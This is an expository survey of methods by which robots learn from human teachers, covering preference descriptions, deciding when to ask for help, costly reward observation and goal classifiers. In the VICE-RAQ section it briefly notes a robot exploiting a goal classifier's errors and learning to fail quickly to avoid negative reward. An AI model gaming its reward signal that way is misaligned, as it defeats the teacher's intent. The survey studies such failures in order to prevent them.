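To ask a feature question, the designer must already know which features might matter. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher name them. The teacher watches two complete runs, types the ways they differ, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and says which run is better in each. In the paper's example, a robot has to move toast to a plate with a spatula. In one run it uses its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which run is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic.

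For each description, the algorithm predicts a reward for each of the two runs and applies the logistic formula to those rewards. A single reward model handles all the descriptions. It starts from a pretrained vision-language model, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as the same quantity. The robot's policy then learns to imitate recorded runs, taking each run's scores as part of its input. The user asks for high scores to get good behaviour, and can later ask for a different combination without retraining the robot.

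On four real tasks, including folding shorts and laying a table, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. For the toast task, people made 295 comparisons between runs and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 descriptions. Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall preference, because people watched the two videos once and answered about five questions.

Part of the advantage of free descriptions could come from having more answers. In simulation, Torne and colleagues also gave the single-preference method a matching number of comparisons. When the task was to place objects in containers, the success rate was then 84 per cent with free descriptions and 79 per cent with single preferences, a difference within the margin of error. Free descriptions still did much better on the other task, which required a combination of speed and position missing from the recorded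 runs.

The descriptions also changed as the robot improved. People teaching it to fold shorts first judged whether each fold happened, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. If teachers give only a single score, their early and late feedback conflict when their standards rise, as happened with GUIDE's teachers. Naming the qualities avoids this conflict because later judgements add a new standard without changing the old one.

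The teacher volunteers these descriptions when she sees a pair of runs, and the robot does not ask questions of its own. Torne and colleagues add that, unlike chatbots, the large models that now control robots from images and instructions cannot yet adjust immediately to spoken criticism. The robot can therefore learn from her words only through a reward model and another round of training.

### A goal that is not on the list

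Bayes' rule can only move probability between the candidate goals that the designer has included. Suppose the FETCH-POMDP robot sees two spoons on the table, but the teacher wants a third one that is still in the drawer. The robot points at the left spoon, and she truthfully says "no". Bayes' rule then raises its belief in the right spoon to 0.99, so it expects a reward of almost 10 for handing that spoon over. It is certain to lose 12.5 instead, because she doesn't want that spoon either.

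Asking more questions does not help. If the robot asks about all six objects on the table and is told "no" each time, every candidate goal fits five of the answers well and one badly. If the robot started out considering all six equally likely, it does so again after the last answer, and it has lost 36 points by asking.

A designer can add "something else" as a candidate. If its starting probability is 0.05 and each spoon's is 0.475, a "no" to one spoon raises it to 0.09 and a "no" to the other raises it to 0.84. The robot could then ask an open question, such as "What should I bring?" But a large penalty for asking can keep the robot from getting that far. After the first "no", the other spoon has a probability of 0.90, and at a penalty of 6 points per question the robot would hand it over without checking. If giving up earns 0, a second question is worthwhile only when the penalty is below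 about 1.2 points.

The designer could also have the robot check whether any candidate goal explains the answers. Six refusals in a row have a probability below 1 per cent whichever object on the table the teacher wants. Rosenthal and colleagues' robot used a similar test to detect that its model of people's availability was no longer accurate.

The error is harder to detect when the hidden quantity is a reward function. Suppose the designer lists speed and distance from obstacles as features, but the teacher cares about noise. If the quiet clips are also the slow ones, her choices perfectly fit a preference for slowness. Each answer makes the robot more certain of that preference, and it may later choose a slow movement that is loud. If noise is unrelated to the listed features, her answers look random, and the robot may keep asking without learning what she wants.

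Shah and colleagues' rules have a similar gap. Each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, so it cannot express "either a fork or a spoon". After one demonstration with only a fork and one with only a spoon, a rule that requires either utensil would conflict with one of the demonstrations, so the robot may conclude that it can leave out both.

Free descriptions reduce this risk, since a teacher can type "noise" even if no engineer thought of it. The robot must still be able to sense the quality she describes, and a reward model that receives only camera images can't detect motor noise. Torne and colleagues also fix the set of descriptions before each round of training the policy, so a quality she first mentions after that has no effect until the next round.

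## Asking what to do next

A teacher may know which way the robot should turn without being able to give the robot's coordinates or put a number on her preferences. The robot can then ask about the action itself: "I think I should go left. Is that right?" Her reply settles the current step and is also evidence against any candidate goal or map that would have led to a different reply. She replies before the robot acts, whereas Advise's "right" and "wrong" labels come afterward. The robot can therefore learn that a move is bad without making it, but the difficult part is deciding when to ask.

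### The expected loss from guessing

Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, gave the robot a set of candidate POMDPs, each with its own rewards and probabilities. The robot holds a probability p(m) for each candidate m. It also computes Q_m(b_m, a), the expected return from action a if m is the true model and b_m is the robot's belief under it. If a*_m is the best action according to m, the Bayes risk of action a is

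BR(a) = Σ p(m) · [Q_m(b_m, a) − Q_m(b_m, a*_m)]

Each bracket is the return the robot loses by taking a when m is true, so it is 0 or negative. The robot finds the action whose Bayes risk is closest to 0. If that risk is still below −ξ, where ξ is the penalty for asking a question, the robot asks before acting.

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a meeting room or go around it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to a model in which the teacher doesn't mind the shortcut, and 0.2 to one in which she does.

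| Action | Return if she doesn't mind | Return if she minds | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the room | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−20 − 6) = −5.2 |
| Around it | 6 | 6 | 0.8 × (6 − 10) + 0.2 × 0 = −3.2 |

Going around has the smaller expected loss, 3.2. The robot asks if the penalty for asking is 1, but goes around without asking if the penalty is 4.

The 3.2 is also the value of information of a perfect reply for this trip only. The rule leaves out the reply's value on later trips because it assumes that the uncertainty about the model will disappear after the next step anyway. If asking reduced the reward by 4, the robot would therefore take the detour every day and lose 3.2 each time on average, although one reliable answer could end the loss permanently.

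After a reply, the robot lowers the probability of the candidate models that disagree with the reply but doesn't discard them. Doshi and colleagues allowed a 0.3 chance that a good model would disagree, because the planner is approximate and the teacher can be wrong. If she says "go through", the probability that she doesn't mind rises from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.90. The expected loss from going through is then 2.5. If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot asks again on the next trip and stops after three such replies, when the expected loss has fallen to 0.5.

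In the experiments, a program that had access to the true model acted as the teacher. The table shows how far each robot's reward fell short of the optimum, so smaller numbers are better.

| Task | Learning with questions | Learning without questions | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (2 states) | 33.3 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Shuttle (8 states) | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gridworld (26 states) | 21.4 | 102 | 33.1 |
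| Hallway (57 states) | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The robot that asked did best every time, but it was the only one that could find out what the teacher wanted, because none of the robots received a reward signal while learning. In the hallway task, it was still asking at nearly every step after 50 runs. The result in the table comes from a version in which Doshi and colleagues told the robot which states could follow which.

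They also argue that the questions must eventually stop, because each reply rules out at least one of a finite number of distinguishable reward functions. With rewards between −10 and 10, γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 1 per question, their formula gives 400 such functions for one unknown reward and 64 million for three.

### Keeping every option that might be right

A robot that plans with a large language model usually works from the model's confidence in each possible next step, rather than from a list of candidate POMDPs. This confidence can be badly wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system that uses past cases to correct for this.

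The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To decide which options to keep, the system uses N past cases in which people marked the correct option. The score for each past case is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. The system sorts these scores from smallest to largest. If the designer accepts a failure rate of ε, the threshold q̂ is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the teacher to choose.

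With 19 past cases and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 17th smallest score, since 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. When the language model gives the red cup 0.75 and the blue cup 0.15, the robot fetches the red one. When the model gives them 0.55 and 0.30, the robot keeps both options and asks which cup to fetch.

This works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The correct option stays in the set if the new case's score is among the lowest 17, which has a probability of 17/20, or 85 per cent. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate.

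That 85 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Ren and colleagues prove a stronger statement for a single set of 400 cases: with 99 per cent probability over the choice of those cases, the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks. For a target of 85 per cent, this means calibrating to a failure rate of about 11 per cent instead of 15. The proof assumes that:

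- the past cases and the new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution;
- the teacher picks the correct option whenever it is in the set, and supplies the missing action if the correct choice is "not listed";
- the text that describes the scene to the language model is accurate;
- the robot can carry out the step it has chosen.

For a task with several steps, the score comes from the step where the language model assigned the lowest confidence to the correct option, so one threshold applies to the whole sequence.

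The guarantee applies to the average over all tasks. If a tenth of the requests concern medicine, a robot allowed to fail 15 per cent of the time could get every medical request wrong.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo by giving real robots deliberately ambiguous instructions. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a fixed threshold. They set that threshold so that both methods chose correct plans equally often.

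| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | No questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, the plans met the target but the completed tasks did not, presumably because the robot could not always carry out a correct plan. Success also required many questions. In the sorting task, where each trial had several steps, the robot asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. KnowNo keeps the average number of options in the set small, but this does not necessarily minimise how often the robot asks, a goal Ren and colleagues leave to future work.

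### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A failure rate of 15 per cent may be acceptable for toy food, but not for a robot that works near stairs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A robot can find out which is which only by trying one, unless it has a teacher to ask.

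An earlier article, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), examines how many questions such a robot needs. At each of T steps, the robot sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks the teacher for her action. Each action has some probability of avoiding disaster, but the robot never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps safely, and the robot's regret is the teacher's chance minus its own. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The loss of safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

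This assumption alone is not enough. They prove that, in the worst case, the regret approaches 1 for any robot whose number of questions grows more slowly than T. Suppose there are two actions and 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own right action, and the robot asks only a few hundred questions in a million steps. It has to guess at nearly every step and acts wrongly about half a million times. If a wrong action has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster, the robot's chance of avoiding disaster throughout is about 4 in a million, while the teacher would have been certain to avoid it.

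The result is better if the teacher's policy also belongs to a known class that a program could learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. The algorithm then keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times it asks the teacher what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her reply, which limits how often it is wrong. At other times it draws a policy according to the weights, but takes the action that policy chooses only if the teacher chose the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks her. This check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

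With this algorithm, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table applies these rates to a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, so it shows how the bounds scale but does not predict a real robot's behaviour.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
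| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

Both columns approach 0 as T grows, but for n = 10 the share of steps with a question would take 10⁴² steps to fall to 10 per cent. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a real robot would need a much shorter description in which similar situations are close together.

The 2024 article deals only with avoiding disaster, while the 2025 one also covers ordinary reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in an MDP with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no restarts, the robot's average reward per step can approach the teacher's while the share of steps on which it asks a question approaches 0. They compare the robot's reward with what the teacher would have earned from the same starting state, so an irreversible mistake, such as falling down the stairs, counts against the robot even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

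If no teacher is available, the robot may be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that declining can replace asking in some settings. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the robot has no safe way to explore, and its average loss might not shrink over time.

### Training a robot to ask

A designer can also leave out an explicit rule and reward the robot for asking well during training. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, did this in simulated homes. The robot hears a request such as "bring the cup", finds several cups, and at each step chooses between 116 skills and a question such as "Is it the red cup?" The replies identify an object instead of an action, but a single policy decides when to ask and what to do next. The reward at each step is

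r = r₁ · success + r₂ · subgoal + r₃ · useful question − r₄ · question over budget − r₅

Each named term is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and r₅ is a small penalty for every step. A separate language model with access to the simulator's records identified in advance which subgoals and questions would help.

The trained robot completed 89.8 per cent of its errands in homes it had not seen, and 65.2 per cent of new tasks that required more questions than those in training. When rewarded only for final success, it never completed an errand, probably because it hardly ever reached that reward by chance. When rewarded for subgoals but not for questions, it completed 34.9 per cent of errands in unseen homes and 16.5 per cent of the new tasks.

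The robot asked about 2.6 times the minimum number of questions, although it lost reward for every question beyond the minimum. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed it more questions during training, it asked more and succeeded more often. The training relied on the simulator's record of which object the user wanted, and a home robot would not have that record.

Language models without such training seem to respond poorly to penalties for asking questions. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports on seven models that could consult an expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score. At the highest waiting penalty, where a model that maximised its score would never ask, they asked in 20 to 96 per cent of cases. All seven asked more when they were less confident, but six of them also asked more when the waiting penalty was higher.

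### A teacher of unknown reliability

KnowNo assumes that the teacher's answers are right, and Plaut's robots aim only to match her. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, make her reliability part of the hidden state, so the robot learns about it from her suggestions. The probability that she suggests action a in state s is

P(a | s, λ) ∝ exp(λ · Q(s, a))

Here λ measures her reliability. If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, a teacher with λ = 0 is equally likely to suggest each, while one with λ = 1 suggests them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The robot keeps a joint belief over the state and λ, which can be 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10.

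Suppose the robot knows the state and thinks λ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If the teacher suggests the best action, the probability that λ = 2 rises to 0.72. If she suggests the worst, it falls to 0.05, because a teacher with λ = 2 would make that mistake less than 2 per cent of the time. When the robot is unsure of the state, a strange suggestion may instead mean that the teacher has seen something the robot has not. A joint belief over the state and λ allows for both explanations.

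Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this in Tag, a simulated chase in which asking takes up a turn. Without advice, the robot's average reward per chase was −10.8.

| Simulated teacher | Robot's assumption | Questions per chase | Reward per chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | λ = 5 | 21.6 | −15.0 |
| | Learns λ | 0.33 | −11.3 |
| Nearly always right (λ = 10) | λ = 5 | 3.2 | −7.05 |
| | Learns λ | 3.0 | −7.06 |

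The robot that learned λ soon stopped relying on the random teacher, and with the good teacher it did almost as well as the trusting robot. A third version allowed for a 5 per cent chance at each step that the teacher's reliability had changed. It adapted faster when the teacher's advice got worse, but with a teacher who was always random it kept asking, averaging 5.75 questions per chase, and earned −12.6.

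A robot also has to ask the teacher questions to learn about her. In RockSample, a task about collecting valuable rocks, each question reduced the reward by 1, and the robot meant to learn λ never asked any. With a nearly perfect teacher, a robot that assumed λ = 5 earned 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. The robot meant to learn λ missed this gain because its initial doubts about the teacher kept it from asking the questions that could have corrected them.

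The experiments used simulated teachers. Since λ is never negative, the model cannot represent a teacher who is consistently wrong, so the robot can at best learn to ignore her.

### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the delivery robot is now 95 per cent sure that the teacher doesn't mind the short cut. The expected loss from going through the room is 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 points, and asking loses 1 point, so the Bayes-risk rule still has the robot ask. With a threshold of 0.2, KnowNo's confidence set contains only one option, so the robot would go through without asking. If the robot instead has to choose between two cups with a probability of 0.5 each, and the wrong one loses only 1 point, the expected loss is 0.5 points. The robot then picks a cup under the Bayes-risk rule but asks under KnowNo. The similarity check in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't take into account the probability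 or size of a loss, and has the robot ask if it has no comparable case to go by.

The experiments used different tasks, so their figures are not a ranking.

| Rule | Questions | Task success | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | Nearly every step in the largest task, before extra help | Closest to the optimum in four tasks | A good model is among the candidates and has a fair probability |
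| Confidence set | 58–67% of steps | 74–76%, against 38–51% without questions | New tasks resemble the calibration cases |
| Similarity check | Share approaches 0, very slowly if n is large | Approaches the teacher's (proof only) | Similar situations call for similar actions |
| Trained policy | About 2.6 times the minimum | 90% in new homes, 65% on harder tasks | New tasks resemble the training tasks |
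| Learned reliability | 0.33 to 5.3 per chase | From slightly worse to much better than without advice | The teacher's worst mistakes are her rarest |

Wrong probabilities are most harmful under the Bayes-risk rule. If the robot assigns only a 2 per cent probability to the model in which the teacher minds, the expected loss is 0.52 and the robot doesn't ask. If she does mind, it will disturb her meetings every day, and without a reward signal it has no reason to reconsider. KnowNo asks more often when its probabilities are poor. With GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of what the answers said, it still chose correct plans 87 per cent of the time but asked in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

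This protection depends on labelled examples from the robot's own surroundings. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. A Bayesian rule also benefits from such data. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) bounds the loss when a language-model agent uses labelled examples to estimate how far to trust its own signs of uncertainty. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

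## Paying to see the reward

After a robot acts, it can ask its teacher, "How well did that go?" The teacher's answer is the reward for that step, so the algorithm can use it like any other reward. Each question interrupts the teacher, so the robot has to decide which steps are worth asking about.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this. At each step, the robot chooses an action and whether to look at the reward. Its objective is the sum of all rewards minus a fixed amount c for each look. Rewards the robot doesn't see still count in full, just as a parcel delivered to the wrong room is a failure even if nobody complains.

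In the simplest version there is only one state, and the robot chooses among the same few actions n times. The robot's regret compares it with one that knew the best action from the start and never looked:

regret = expected value of Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c · Qₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the robot looks and 0 if it doesn't.

### When a look is worth the fee

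Suppose one action always earns 0.6. The robot has not tried the other action, which earns either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds. A look costs 2. If the robot tries the second action once and looks, it earns 0.5 on average in that round and pays 2. From then on it repeats the better action, which earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Over n rounds the expected total is

0.5 − 2 + 0.8 · (n − 1) = 0.8n − 2.3

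The known action earns 0.6n, so the trial pays off when n is above 11.5, that is, from 12 repetitions on.

| Repetitions | Known action only | One trial with a look | Second action throughout, no look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 60 | 77.7 | 50 |

Trying the second action without looking is never worthwhile here, because it earns less on average and teaches the robot nothing. If the robot looks at all, it should look in the first round, when it has the most rounds left to use the answer. Krueger and colleagues argue more generally that if a look is not worth the fee now, it won't be worth it in the next round either, because the robot will know no more and will have fewer rounds left. The best strategy is therefore to look for some number of rounds and then never again.

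Deciding when to stop looking is harder if rewards vary. Suppose the second action gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. One look that shows a 1 raises the action's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.58, still below the first action's 0.6. Since no single look can change the robot's choice, a robot that considers one look at a time values each look at 0 and never looks. Yet two looks that both show a 1 would raise the expected reward to 0.64. Over 1,000 rounds, knowing the true probability would add an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 50 points, while each trial with a look lowers the total by about 2.1 points.

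Optimism, a common way to make a robot explore, doesn't help either. An optimistic robot chooses whatever could turn out best. An action earns the same reward whether or not the robot pays to see that reward, so paying the fee can never be the better option.

Krueger and colleagues' own rule estimates how many looks in a row, m, it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the favourite. The robot pays for a look only if the total fee, c · m, is less than a constant times the loss it expects from settling on the favourite now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the fee changed.

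Paying to see rewards also makes learning slower in the worst case. Over n rounds, regret grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when the robot sees every reward. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 over a million rounds.

### Which states to ask about

In a task with many states, some rewards are never worth asking about. One of Krueger and colleagues' test tasks is a long corridor that forks at the end. Every route passes through the corridor, so knowing its rewards cannot change what the robot does, and it should ask only about the two end states. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives an example in which the fork comes early. The rewards all along both branches then help the robot choose between them, so it should ask about every state.

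Krueger and colleagues set the number of looks for each state and action with the formula

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing this reward, and k sets how readily the robot asks to see it. With 1,000 episodes left, a gain of 0.05 per episode, a fee of 10 and k = 1, the robot would ask five times. It can also learn where its actions lead without paying, so it may benefit from exploring the map before it pays to see any rewards.

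The formula did well in the forked corridor. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned more than its rivals but asked so often that it did worse overall. When the fee was high, a robot that never asked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues do not present these tests as a rigorous evaluation. Schulze and Evans later treated the robot's belief about the rewards as part of the state, so a planner can work out what asking to see a reward would lead to several steps ahead.

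All this assumes that the teacher answers immediately and reports the reward of the current step. If she judges the action's long-term value, as TAMER assumes, an algorithm that adds up her answers counts the same future success many times, and positive circuits can reappear.

### When the teacher is out

A fee does not always buy an answer. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, study a more general model, the monitored MDP, in which a second process called the monitor decides when the robot can see the reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the teacher is in the room, and its own actions, such as asking her. It also has its own rewards, which is where the fee goes. At each step the robot observes either the true reward of the task or a blank, written ⊥. It tries to maximise

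Σ γᵗ · (task reward + monitor reward)

including the task rewards behind the blanks. In the HOP-POMDP, an absent teacher left the robot unsure where it was. Here the robot knows where it is but not how well it is doing.

Reading a blank as 0 can mislead the robot. Suppose the corridor robot can see its usual reward of −1 per step and 0 on arrival by giving up 0.2 of reward per look. If blanks count as 0, pacing forever without looking appears to have a return of 0, although its true return at γ = 0.9 is −10. Walking straight to the goal without looking also appears to have a return of 0. Each look reveals a −1 or a 0 and subtracts 0.2, so looking can only lower the apparent return. The robot therefore has no reason to go to the goal or to find out that it should.

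With a reward of +1 for arriving and 0 for other steps, the robot makes the opposite mistake. Arriving without seeing the reward appears to be worth 0, while arriving and seeing it is worth 0.8. The robot therefore gives up some reward to look on every trip, long after it has learned what the goal is worth.

Skipping the update when the reward is blank is no better, because the robot never learns what to do when nobody is watching. A reward model solves the problem in simple cases. Once the robot has observed a reward of −1 for a step, the model fills in −1 for that step whether or not the teacher is there.

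*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compared these three treatments on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 room. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It also loses 0.2 each time it asks to see the reward. The task has more than 10²¹ states, so the robot used neural networks instead of tables. With a reward model, it came close to the best possible return and soon stopped asking. When unseen rewards counted as 0, it kept asking all the time. When the algorithm skipped them, it asked whenever it watered a plant.

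### Finding rewards that are hard to see

A reward model can only fill in rewards the robot has seen before, so the robot still has to observe them first. Parisi and colleagues show how a robot can fail to do this in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The robot can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic robot initially assumes that both coins are valuable. It takes the near one without pressing the button and sees nothing that would correct its estimate, so it takes the near one again.

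Their solution separates exploring from earning. The algorithm counts how often the robot has tried each action in each state, and finds the least-tried pair. If N is that pair's count after t steps, the robot goes there whenever

log t / N > threshold

Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. With a threshold of 1, it would explore after 1,000 steps if it had tried some pair fewer than 7 times, and after a million steps if fewer than 14 times. Exploration becomes rarer but never stops. To get to the chosen pair quickly, the robot learns a separate set of values that depend only on how soon it can get there. It can always observe whether it has arrived, so blanks do not affect how it learns these values.

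The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, another penalized the robot for each look, and a third used a button. With the fourth, the robot could ask several experts, only one of whom was available at a time. With the fifth, it had to perform a sequence of actions that carried penalties before it could see any reward. The researchers ran each of six exploration methods 100 times on every combination of grid world and monitor, and only theirs found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. The optimistic robot failed even with the first monitor. But the guarantee requires that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply if the robot can fall down the stairs and never recover.

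Some rewards can never be seen, for instance those in a cellar that the teacher never visits. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot with three choices. One leads to a snake and another to gold. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the robot can never see which. The robot takes the gold because it plans as if any reward it can never see were the lowest possible.

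Their algorithm has to reach this caution without giving up too soon. It starts with an optimistic estimate,

estimated reward = average reward seen + β / √N

where N is the number of times the robot has seen this reward. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one look and 0.1 after 100. If the robot can never see the reward, the bonus never shrinks and the robot keeps trying forever. The algorithm therefore uses the lowest possible reward until the robot has seen a real one. That alone would discourage the robot from rewards that are merely hard to see, so the algorithm also has it spend some of its time trying to observe them. It learned faster than Parisi and colleagues' method in about four dozen benchmarks.

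### Guessing rewards from similar places

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested whether a reward model can generalise from one half of a room to the other, as a person would when watering plants. They let the robot see rewards only in the left half, and it watered the plants about equally well on both sides. Without generalisation the task would have no solution, because the robot's observations don't rule out that the plants on the right should stay dry.

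The researchers then put cacti on the unwatched side, where watering one loses 1 point. The simulator described cacti differently from ordinary plants, but the robot watered them at a similar rate. The model's squared error was about two billion times larger on unseen rewards than on seen ones, mostly because the error on seen rewards was so small. A model can therefore be almost perfect on everything the teacher has judged and still be wrong about something new.

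In a final test, the robot learned about plants and cacti on the watched side and then met new kinds of plant on the unwatched side. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different starting points. To choose a policy, they repeatedly drew ten models and improved the policy's average result under the worst one or the worst five. Where the models disagree about a plant, at least one is likely to predict a penalty.

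With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind of plant about 4 times per run, more often than the ordinary plants on the watched side, although this varied a lot between runs. The three numbers that described this plant were the exact opposite of those for a cactus, which may have made it look like an especially good plant. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often and gave ordinary plants 16 to 30 per cent more water. If the new plants had needed water, these policies would have let them dry out.

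### Success labels and goal classifiers

On a physical robot, a teacher often cannot put a number on a single movement, but she can say whether a mug is on its coaster. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, built a method called VICE-RAQ on such success labels. The robot learns a goal classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability p that a camera image shows the finished task. The loop runs as follows:

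1. The teacher supplies images of successful outcomes, 80 for each task on the real robot.
2. The classifier learns to tell these from images that the robot has collected during practice.
3. The robot practises, with log p as its reward.
4. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the teacher the image with the highest p since its last question. If she says that it shows success, the image joins the examples, and the loop continues from step 2.

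The logarithm gives the robot some guidance before it succeeds. The reward is −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.7 when p is 0.5 and almost 0 when p is 0.99. Because the reward is never positive, it cannot create positive circuits. But if a failure can end the run early, the robot may learn to fail quickly to avoid further negative rewards.

Step 2 guards against the robot exploiting the classifier's errors. A classifier trained only on a fixed set of images may give a wrongly high p in situations unlike any of them. Since the robot seeks a high p, it will tend to find these errors and repeat them. VICE-RAQ treats whatever the robot has been doing as a counterexample, which lowers p in those situations. Some of the counterexamples will be real successes, and the teacher's labels help the classifier still recognize them.

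The choice of question in step 4 serves the same purpose. Singh and colleagues found that asking about images with a high p worked better than asking about images with p near 0.5, where an answer gives the most information. This is because only an image with a high p can be a false success.

They tested the method on a robot arm that saw the task only through a camera. The table gives success rates over ten trials for the full method and for versions that left out the robot's own counterexamples, the questions, or both.

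| | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Putting a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice time | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The teacher labelled at most about one time step in 250. Ten trials are few, since a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would succeed in all ten about one time in nine. The fixed classifier's complete failure is more convincing because the classifier also failed in most of the simulated runs. Singh and colleagues add that, early in training, it is easier to say whether an attempt succeeded than to compare two equally bad clips.

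### Corrections, advantages and automatic judges

Newer systems combine judgements of the outcome with help during the attempt. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which a person can take over while a real robot is learning. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and interventions together and trains on both with an algorithm that can learn from actions the robot did not choose. *ReF-HIL* builds on the same idea, training a real arm on five tasks. Training on each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then makes corrections through a hand-held controller.

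In a takeover, a person shows the robot what to do, while a success label records whether the attempt worked. Takeovers can make these labels less informative, because success after a rescue is little evidence of what the robot can do alone. *ReF-HIL* therefore evaluates some of its final policies separately, without intervention. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and several successors for not explicitly dealing with changes in the camera images. A success detector that works from images would have the same weakness.

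RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, learns from attempts of mixed quality. *ExToken* (2026) describes its two stages. First, a value function fitted to recorded attempts estimates the advantage of each action. Then the robot's policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with an extra input, a marker, that indicates whether the action's advantage was good or bad. In the resulting robot model, *π*0.6* (2025), the marker has only two values. When the robot is working, its designer sets the marker to "good".

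With such a method, a robot could learn something about individual steps even if the teacher judges only whether each whole attempt succeeded. Suppose 60 per cent of recorded attempts that passed through one situation ended in success, and 80 per cent of those that passed through another. An action that leads from the first situation to the second has an advantage of about 0.2, so the algorithm marks it "good" even if that attempt later failed.

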